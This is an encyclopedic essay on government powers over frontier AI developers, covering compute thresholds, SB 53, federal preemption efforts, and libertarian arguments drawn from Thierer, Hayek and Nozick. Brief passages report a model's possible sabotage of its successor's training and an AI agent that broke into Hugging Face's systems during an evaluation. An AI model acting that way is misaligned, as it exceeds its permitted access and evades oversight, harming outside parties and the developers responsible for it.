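# Government regulation of frontier AI: libertarian, socialist and intermediate positions on state authority over developers

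## The powers a state can hold over AI developers

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and proposed laws on what governments may require of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some proposals would leave those companies under the same law as any other business, some would have officials inspect their models, and others would bring the companies into public ownership or forbid part of their work. People disagree partly about facts, especially how dangerous the models are, and partly about political principle. Those who share a forecast about the technology can still differ over what a state may compel its citizens to do about it.

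### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains such models. These definitions are too imprecise for a statute, so legislators use measurable proxies. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

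One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so it would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million such chips at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Together, those chips could in principle do the same work in less than two days.

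Few companies can pay for computing on this scale. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a rich newcomer could still find chips.

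A fixed compute threshold will also cover more companies as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators anticipated this and required a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses financial thresholds instead. It would classify a developer as "large" if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million and its qualifying expenditure is at least $1 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. A federal executive order relies on classified benchmarks, as the law firm Mintz (2026) noted. Benchmarks measure ability more directly than computing power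 does, but the public cannot check which models fall under the order if the benchmarks are secret.

### Development and deployment

Development means training a model and using it inside the company. Deployment means releasing it to customers or the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat internal use as a separate stage, in which the model already does useful work but only within the organisation that made it. At this stage it often has weaker safeguards than the version customers would get, and wider access, for instance to private code or to the systems that train the next model.

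That stage can last weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes two ways harm could start during such a period. The model might misbehave on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor, or an employee might misuse or steal it.

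An incident in July 2026 showed that the harm can spread beyond the developer. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI said, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), that it had been running an evaluation with deliberately reduced safeguards and that the models involved included one it had not yet released.

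Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at the two companies have since argued for keeping the strongest models in-house permanently, and others for an end to training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing models, but the Hugging Face breach supports this claim.

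A state that controls only the release of AI models therefore leaves their development and internal use uncontrolled. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025, would prohibit the deployment of a covered model unless its developer takes part in a government evaluation programme, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Yet Kwon and Casper point out that its enforcement would begin only with external release, regardless of what a model could do before then. California and New York cover internal use, but neither makes clear how "extensively" a company must use a model before it has to review the safeguards. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is federal oversight of both development and deployment.

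But rules on development are harder to justify than rules on release. A released model resembles other products, and states have long set conditions on what people sell. Under a rule on development, officials enter a private laboratory before anyone has bought anything, and they may end up deciding which experiments its researchers can run. There are precedents, such as the government inspectors on site at American nuclear plants and the requirement that drug companies submit trial plans to the regulator before testing begins. Such access also creates a security risk, because officials then hold secrets that a thief or a rival would want.

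### From ordinary law to prohibition

The powers a state might hold over AI developers vary in how intrusive they are, and one bill can combine several of them. H.R. 9925, a bill in the current Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce quickly suspend or limit both development and deployment, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. It would also preempt some state laws, meaning that the federal rule would override them.

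| Power | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law only | Prosecutors charge a developer with fraud under the statute that covers every business. |
| Liability after harm | A court orders a developer to compensate a hospital whose computers its model disabled. |
| Disclosure | California makes large frontier developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, under the law in AGORA. |
| Audit | Federal evaluators obtain a model's code and training data on request, under the 2025 bill that Biometric Update describes. |
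| Power to stop a release | The Secretary of Commerce suspends a model's deployment, under the bill that PolicyRisk summarises. |
| Part ownership | A public fund holds half of a developer's shares, the idea behind a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. |
| Full ownership | The state acquires all the shares and appoints the directors. |
| Prohibition | A statute makes it a crime for anyone to train a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. |

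Under the first five powers, the developer's owners decide what to build, and the state sets limits, demands information or makes them pay. A state with a controlling share can itself decide what the company builds. It also gains from the company's success, so it may judge the company's risks more leniently. Public ownership still leaves open how safe the work should be. A state-owned laboratory can skip safety precautions, so it would need someone to inspect it.

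Prohibition, by contrast, gives the state no new capability and does not replace a company's owners. If the ban covers public bodies, it denies the technology to the government as well. Someone who fears what governments would do with superintelligence could consistently favour a ban and oppose nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its control to the state.

For this reason, the table's order is only approximate. A public fund with a small stake and no votes may interfere less than an auditor, and a narrow ban on one kind of model leaves a company otherwise free. A state can also become an owner without taking anyone's property. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on Schneier on Security, proposes a "public option", a publicly directed AI project that would compete with private developers.

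### Five positions and the grounds for them

Five positions on these powers recur in the debate. Libertarians hold that the state may stop force, fraud and violations of rights, but may not otherwise direct what developers build. Classical liberals think a limited state under general rules is necessary but see its discretionary power as a constant danger, so they object less to a published rule for all developers than to an official who judges each model as he sees fit. Socialists hold that the public or the workers should own or govern frontier AI, because they consider private control unjust or dangerous. Supporters of state control want the government to direct frontier development, whether or not it owns the companies. A general who wants the best models for the army may hold this view without being a socialist, and a socialist who favours worker ownership may reject it. The intermediate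 position leaves developers privately owned but imposes duties on them that the state can enforce.

A position is a view about who may decide, which is separate from the reasons for holding it. Five kinds of reasons matter most here. The argument from property and liberty is that interfering with the people who bought the chips and wrote the code is justified only if they have done something wrong. Arguments from equality are about who gains from AI and who controls it. Arguments from welfare are about consequences for people's lives, such as wealth, health or lost jobs. Those who argue from autonomy want people to keep directing their own lives, and some of them add that nobody should live under another's unchecked power, even if it goes unused. The argument from survival is that no other good can make up for human extinction.

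People can take the same position on regulation for different reasons. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares three manifestos, each from a different camp. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with money at stake in the technology industry, opposes regulation because "everything good is downstream of growth." This is an argument from welfare, so evidence that regulation raised growth would count against it. Such evidence would not affect the case of a strict libertarian, who would defend the same policy as a matter of right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, calls for a halt or strict control. The Distributed AI Research Institute, concerned with inequality and present harms, upholds a right to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. The two institutes might oppose the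 same model for unrelated reasons. Because the comparison uses only one text per camp, it illustrates the range of arguments but cannot show how common each view is.

Disclosure has perhaps the widest support of all the powers. People concerned with survival want early warning of dangerous abilities, and those concerned with equality want to see what the powerful are doing. Even a libertarian can accept the part of SB 53 that forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, since it is close to long-standing fraud law. These supporters may disagree later if researchers find a reliable way to keep models under control, which would weaken the survival argument for inspecting developers but not the equality argument.

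The positions also do not follow party lines. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Their joint sponsorship is evidence that they agree on a set of powers, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

### Three questions, and the problem of legitimacy

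Any such law or proposal raises three questions: what the state may compel, on what ground, and who checks the state. California's SB 53, for example, compels large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The main ground is preventing catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The legislature's findings add two further grounds, competition and public trust.

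The third question has the least complete answer. Reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised annual summary of the incidents, starting in 2027. There are good reasons for secrecy about dangerous models, but it leaves citizens little way to judge whether the office does its job. The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's text also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which may itself use frontier models.

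All three questions raise the problem of political legitimacy, which is the problem of explaining why an order binds people who disagree with it. A common democratic answer is that the order binds them because of how it was made. Those who lost the vote had a say, can go to court, and may win next time. Another answer is that people have consented, openly or tacitly, to live under the state's laws. Some scholars instead use the word descriptively. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. A ruler can be legitimate in this sense without having a right to rule, since a population may accept a ruler who has no such right.

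Abiri argues that AI companies have a legitimacy problem of their own. They write rules that shape what people may say and learn, and some publish a "constitution" for their models, but no political community authorised them to do this. Fair procedures and appeals may improve how a company uses this power, but they cannot justify its having the power in the first place. Abiri is concerned with everyday control over speech and access, and the argument may or may not extend to a company that decides to risk catastrophe on everyone's behalf.

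There is a serious case that an AI developer needs no public mandate. It commands nobody and only imposes a risk, as drivers and chemical plants do, and nobody thinks that each car journey needs a public mandate. But drivers take their risks under traffic laws that a legislature made and can change, and their insurers can usually pay for the damage. No insurer could compensate for a catastrophe that killed most of the people with a claim. If traffic is the right comparison, it suggests that a developer needs no public vote on each model but does need some public decision about how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could decide in the developers' favour and leave them alone. Even then, its mandate would not cover people in other countries, who would also bear the risk. Where a legislature has passed no special rule, it is debatable whether it has accepted the risk or has simply not decided.

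## No special rules for AI: Adam Thierer and the campaign to block state laws

A legislature may deliberately choose not to pass special laws for AI developers. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for more than a decade that this is usually the right choice for a new technology. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop American states from passing such laws, and Thierer was among the campaign's most active defenders.

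### Permission by default

Thierer starts by asking whether inventors must get officials' consent before they develop and release something new, which he calls the "permission question." *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) describes two answers. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, the state may hold back an invention until its developer proves it will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, the state allows experiments by default and deals with problems as they appear. Many supporters of precaution would call his definition too strict, since they only want the state to be able to act against a possible grave harm before anyone has proved it. Thierer allows for mixtures of the two principles. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he compares them to a red and a green light and asks which one the law should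 start closer to.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. New technology is the main source of rising living standards, and nobody can tell beforehand which inventions will matter.
2. People find out what works and what hurts mostly by trying things.
3. A rule that requires permission stops those trials. Its cost is easy to overlook, because nobody misses a product that never existed.
4. People usually adapt to the harms that do appear, and general law already covers many of them.
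5. So anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance must show that it threatens serious harm and that the restriction is worth its cost.

Thierer summed up his position in a 2017 post on Technology Liberation Front, writing that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty." He argues mainly from welfare, though he also values economic freedom for its own sake. He calls permissionless innovation "not an absolutist position" and accepts that government sometimes has to act first, which places him nearer to the classical liberals than to strict libertarians.

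Thierer's evidence is largely historical. In the 1990s Congress left the internet mostly free of special rules, and American companies came to dominate it. Europe regulated earlier and more heavily. In his testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) blames that approach for devastating Europe's digital economy. The comparison gives his argument some support, but Europe also has many languages, separate national markets and less venture capital, so we cannot tell from it how much of the gap is due to regulation.

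### What officials cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason to doubt that officials can pick out valuable inventions in advance. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the facts a central planner would need never exist in one place. A shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty and a manager knows which machine is idle, but much of this knowledge is too local or short-lived to send to a ministry. Prices let people act on it anyway. When a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and users economise without needing to know why. Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure, in which firms learn what people want by offering rival products.

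Thierer applies this to AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly an attack on state ownership. He argues that officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed. A licensing office would face a milder version of the same problem, because it would have to judge a general-purpose model by its uses, most of which customers have not yet discovered.

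But a price reflects a danger only if the buyer or seller has to pay for it. If a model could help a stranger build a weapon, neither the developer nor the customer bears that risk, so the price leaves it out. Hayek accepted this kind of limit in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which allows the state to ban poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use, as long as the rule applies to everyone.

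Knowledge about the dangers of frontier models is also less dispersed than knowledge about ships and machines. A few companies hold most of it, and they can write it down. An official who reads a developer's safety report does not have to guess what customers want. Hayek's argument therefore gives little reason to oppose a state that only asks developers what they already know, though it remains a strong objection to a state that chooses which models to build.

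### Who gains from a rule

Libertarians also doubt that regulators would serve the public even if they knew enough. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A company may have millions of dollars at stake in one rule, while each voter has a few cents, so the company hires lobbyists and the voters do not notice. Established firms particularly value rules that keep newcomers out.

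Large firms can benefit even without lobbying, because many compliance costs are fixed. If a law costs every developer $2 million a year in lawyers and audits, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. Thierer quotes a remark from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, that "paperwork favors the powerful." His testimony also cites Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules.

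California's SB 53 avoids much of this problem by setting a $500 million revenue threshold. For a company just above that threshold, the hypothetical $2 million would be 0.4% of revenue. Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, are more worried about the combined cost of different state laws. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), they argue that one state's reporting and audit rules may look bearable, but the costs add up when several states write different ones.

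Stigler's theory also applies to deregulation. Companies have a strong incentive to lobby for an exemption from the laws of 50 states, and Frazier and Thierer note that venture capital firms support federal preemption. A libertarian can reply that developers gain nothing by capturing a government that has no power over them. That argument suits a simple ban on state rules better than it suits the proposal in Thierer's testimony, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would oversee the safety of frontier models and Congress could give it more authority and money.

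### Code as speech

Some libertarians argue that the First Amendment already forbids much AI regulation. They start from *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. Federal export rules classed such software with munitions and required a licence, so he sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression. It treated the licensing rule as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts almost always strike down such restraints.

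The precedent is weaker than its reputation suggests. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, so the appeal never produced a final ruling. A second appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in 2001 but added that the government has more room to regulate what a program does when a computer runs it.

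If an AI model counted as speech, requiring approval before its release would look like a prior restraint. Elon Musk's company xAI argued in an April 2026 suit against Colorado that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets them automatically, and nobody can read them the way people can read Bernstein's program. People copy weights almost entirely for what they do when a computer runs them, so they get less protection under the 2001 ruling. The best reply is that developers choose the training data and shape the tone and opinions of the model's output, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. That reply supports protecting the output more than protecting the file of weights.

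Outputs have a better claim to First Amendment protection, because readers have a right to receive information and it may not matter whether a person composed it. The courts have not settled this. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Thierer expects a wave of First Amendment suits against state chatbot laws, which he says in the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* "will take years to sort out."

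Courts would almost certainly strike down a law that forbade chatbots to criticise a governor. Requiring developers to protect their model weights from theft, however, restricts no one's expression, even if model outputs are fully protected speech. Disclosure duties are harder to classify because they compel a company to speak. Courts tolerate requirements to state plain facts about a product, but in 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech. A developer could try the same argument against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk.

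### The ten-year moratorium

On 3 April 2025 Thierer recommended a pause on AI rules to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025). Six weeks later the committee approved a pause as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that the House passed on 22 May. Under the bill, no state could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to the text in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*.

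The clause left general law in place, which Frazier and Thierer say includes civil rights law, product defects law, recall powers, the common law and rules against deceptive practices. They quote Lina Khan, a critic of the technology industry who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." States could also pass new laws that treated AI like other systems doing comparable work.

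That may not have left states much room. Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state worried about discrimination in lending could strengthen its rules for all automated decision systems instead of singling out AI. But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, and defined them broadly enough to include ordinary statistical models, so a court might have struck down such a law. States would have had even more trouble addressing catastrophic risk, because a law that treats AI like comparable technology has to name some, and no other product on sale does what a frontier model does.

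Supporters chose a budget bill because it needs only 51 votes in the Senate, while ordinary bills often need 60. Such a bill may contain only provisions with a real effect on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* credits Blackburn with leading the effort to defeat the ban.

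On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck out the provision by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the tally suggests, because Cruz voted with the majority once the provision was lost. Still, supporters could not find 51 votes. Republican critics of preemption included Florida governor Ron DeSantis, according to a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

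### Executive Order 14365

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. Only valid federal law can displace a state law, and a president cannot repeal one, so Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 relied on indirect pressure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband money, and other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws.

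The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but only after the Commerce list came out. It also asked for draft legislation that would not preempt state laws on child safety, most data centre matters or the state's own use of AI.

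The legal basis for the lawsuits was weak. One theory was that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce and so implicitly bars states from burdening it. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* concludes that the order conflicts with how courts have developed the doctrine.

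The Justice Department announced its task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March but was still unpublished in May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's from 2024, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law concerned discrimination by AI in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against it in April, on equal protection rather than free speech grounds. It argued that the law treated people unequally because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

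Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered an injunction, according to Jenner & Block. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

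The campaign can claim part of that result, but Colorado's legislature had already delayed the law in 2025, and Polis had publicly asked Congress to override it. Elsewhere the order deterred few legislators. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. In June the Illinois legislature sent its governor a bill, passed almost unanimously, that built on the frontier laws of California and New York and added an independent audit. By then the White House had given no sign that it would withhold money from any state.

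By the end of November, Congress had not passed a statute preempting state AI laws, and no court had ruled on the Colorado suits. The White House had published its proposal in March. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bill that two House members drafted in June. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. The campaign had helped to weaken an anti-discrimination law, but state regulation of frontier models had grown.

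### Libertarians and accelerationists

The campaign's supporters had different aims. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* attributes the order to "AI accelerationists" in the administration, who think that removing obstacles to development may matter most for outcompeting China. Accelerationists in a stricter sense consider faster AI development good in itself. Some of them believe the universe is already heading toward the spread of intelligence, and want to help it along.

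Thierer gives technology no such standing. *Permissionless Innovation* defends what the writer Matt Ridley calls "rational optimism," and Thierer says its adherents have no "unthinking allegiance to technology." If a government proposed a tax to double the speed of AI development, an accelerationist would have a reason to agree, but a libertarian would object. The libertarian would have no complaint if every developer freely decided to slow down.

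The executive order is hard to classify as libertarian on this test. Its declared policy is to "sustain and enhance" American "global AI dominance," a national goal that some citizens may not share. Thierer's testimony appeals to the same goal, so his case does not rest on liberty alone. But he has also opposed the administration. In June 2026 he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised a federal intervention against Anthropic, though they disagree with the company about regulation, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026).

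### Is preemption central control?

Many libertarians see federalism as a protection against government, because states make different mistakes and people and companies can leave a state that governs badly. A federal ban on state laws removes that competition and leaves one authority in Washington. Trump's executive order added to this worry because no legislature had approved it. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, the conservative lawyers Jipping and Malcolm (2025) hoped that the president would respect federalism as "a critical safeguard for our liberty." Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, describe the result as "managed federalism" and a transfer of legislative authority.

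Thierer answers that preemption of this kind restrains governments and leaves citizens freer. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also stopped the states from regulating fares and routes. In 1998 Congress blocked special state taxes on internet commerce and put no federal tax in their place. On this view, states have no liberty of their own to protect, and a state that restricts a developer threatens freedom as much as a federal agency would.

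He adds that competition between states stops working when one of them can set the rule for all. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for California, so it will follow California's rules everywhere. Thierer cites a 1997 *Cato Journal* article by the law professor Dan Burk, which made this point about the internet. A state that wants lighter rules cannot try them, because its companies already obey the strictest ones.

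This reply is persuasive about rules that change how a model works, but less persuasive about disclosure, because a safety plan published for California does not alter what a Texan can buy. Thierer also argues in his testimony that state officials should not regulate frontier models because they lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. This may be true, but trusting central government because it knows more fits poorly with Hayek's views.

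The greater difficulty is that a later majority in Congress can use the same power to write one strict rule for the whole country, which no developer can escape by moving to another state. R Street saw some of this danger and, in its defence of the order, *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, warned federal agencies not to use it to expand their own powers. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order's direction but noted that the next president could revoke it.

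Democrats won the House in November 2026, and the leading bill there may now let stricter state laws stand. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) writes for Cato that members want "heavy-handed" regulation and that their bills would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono sees a chance for a light national rule. But if the veto is the main safeguard against such regulation, it will last only until the president leaves office or changes position.

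### Harms that nobody can undo

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error," since someone must survive a mistake to learn from it. Thierer (2023) quotes the line in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He accepts part of this argument. *Permissionless Innovation* allows precaution against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives state limits on possessing uranium as an example. In a 2020 post on Technology Liberation Front, Thierer also accepted that genuine existential threats need binding law.

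His conditions are demanding, however. The book adds that precaution makes sense when harm is "highly probable." Suppose a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing 100 million deaths. That harm would be too improbable to meet the condition, yet the expected toll is 100,000 lives. Thierer also tells regulators to weigh benefits against costs, and a cost-benefit analysis would count those lives. His two tests therefore conflict in the very cases that worry people most about frontier AI. The requirement that harm be immediate has a related flaw, because by the time everyone agrees that a catastrophe is close, it may be too late to write a law.

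Thierer replies that anyone can imagine a small chance of disaster from almost any invention, so a state that acted on every such fear would stop progress altogether. He adds that restrictions can lead to deaths, for instance by delaying medicines or safer technology. He also argues that a worldwide halt would fail because rival countries would not honour it. Bostrom accepts that stopping technological development would require something close to an end of invention everywhere.

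These are serious objections to a global ban, but they hardly apply to a law like SB 53, which lets developers continue their work but requires them to report what goes wrong. The 2023 study also argues that controls on AI would fail because research needs only data and computing power that anyone can get. That argument has become less convincing. It may hold for small models, but few companies can afford the computing power that a frontier model requires.

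Londono argues that a government that tightens its rules every time AI becomes more capable has no real policy. But he grants that stronger models will carry additional risks. Keeping the rules fixed therefore needs its own justification, because it means accepting more danger each year.

Trial and error could still work if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face was a useful failure, serious enough to learn from and small enough to repair. But the public can learn only from failures it hears about, so the argument for learning by experience also supports incident reporting. In his testimony, Thierer says that Congress could consider federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. On this point, he and the supporters of California's law disagree mostly about which government should set the requirements.

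Thierer relies on general law for the rest, and nearly all of it takes effect after someone has been hurt or deceived. Such law can make a developer careful beforehand only if the developer expects to be caught and could afford to pay.

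## Liability instead of permits: how libertarians treat risks to people who did not consent

When a developer's negligence kills someone, libertarians say the developer violated that person's rights and must pay. They find it harder to judge a release that might kill people but has not yet done so. The developer did not get those people's consent, and most of them will never be harmed. If only actual harm violates rights, the state has to wait until people die, but if imposing a risk also violates them, the state would have to stop most driving, mining and manufacturing.

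### Why Nozick neither allows nor bans all risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick worked through this dilemma in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism. He describes rights as a boundary around each person, which others may cross with consent. He then asks whether someone may cross it without consent if they pay "full compensation" afterwards, which he defines as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

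In his view, a general rule that lets people infringe others' rights and compensate them afterward fails partly because it causes fear. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does, which would fully make up for the injury. You would spend the month afraid, and so would everyone else who knew the law allowed this. The stranger would compensate only the person he attacked, so the others would get nothing for their fear. The rule also divides gains unfairly. A buyer who needs consent usually has to share some of his gain with the seller, while someone who takes first and pays only compensation keeps all of it. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate, or the compensation may exceed what the person who caused them owns.

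Banning every act that crosses a person's boundaries without consent also fails. A railway cannot know in advance whom its trains will hit, so it cannot ask those people for permission. If the law punished all such accidents, people could not be sure of avoiding punishment even when they meant well, and society would lose the railway.

Some risks must therefore be permissible, but Nozick could not find a principled place to draw the line. If a risk violated your rights once its expected harm to you (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm) reached a fixed amount, that amount could be no more than a penny, because natural-rights theorists hold that even stealing a penny violates rights. Almost everything people do would exceed that limit.

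Liability is an awkward remedy for AI risks that are spread over many people. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and everyone alive is equally exposed. Each person's chance of dying is then about 1 in 80 million. If we value a life at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses in judging safety rules, each person's expected loss is about 16 cents, and nobody would go to court over that. Nozick sees the same difficulty with a polluter who imposes a cost of 20 cents on every American. He suggests letting law firms sue on behalf of the whole public and distribute the money to those who claim it.

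### Consent to risk

The law could also make the developer pay everyone it exposes to the risk, including those who never come to harm. This resembles buying their consent, but collecting and distributing 16 cents for each of 8 billion people would probably cost more than the payments. The payments also would not buy real consent unless people could refuse, and one refusal would then stop the release.

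The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed a cheaper arrangement, which Nozick discusses. People might agree to exchange ordinary risks. For example, I accept the danger from your car because you accept the danger from mine. Nozick objects that a child who dies in an accident has benefited little from this exchange.

Frontier AI also fits the bargain badly because a few companies train the models, and the rest of the population imposes no comparable risk on them. Many people benefit from AI, but buying a subscription is not agreeing to a catastrophe, and some of those at risk are not customers. A libertarian might appeal instead to what people would have agreed to if asked. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, treats such hypothetical consent as reasonable mainly when asking is impossible, as when a doctor treats an unconscious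 passenger on a plane. Asking the whole world about AI is difficult, but people can answer, and many have already said what they think. A vote would let them answer collectively, though a strict libertarian would deny that a majority can consent for everyone else.

### Who pays when the state forbids a risk

Nozick next considers people who could not pay for the harm they might do. A driver with epilepsy may never hurt anyone. If his neighbours, for their own safety, forbid him to drive, he loses something nearly everyone else has and must spend money on taxis. Under Nozick's "principle of compensation", those who gain safety from such a ban must make up for the disadvantage it causes.

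The principle protects only people whom a ban leaves worse off than normal. Nozick excludes a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very dangerous process. The people near the factory may stop him without compensating him, because he is free to earn a living in other ways.

A frontier developer is much more like the manufacturer than the driver. If the state blocked one model, the company could still sell others and its investors could put their money elsewhere. Nozick's libertarianism therefore allows a state to forbid a sufficiently dangerous release without compensating the developer. Nozick does not settle how dangerous a release must be, and he admits leaving the principle "in a somewhat fuzzy state."

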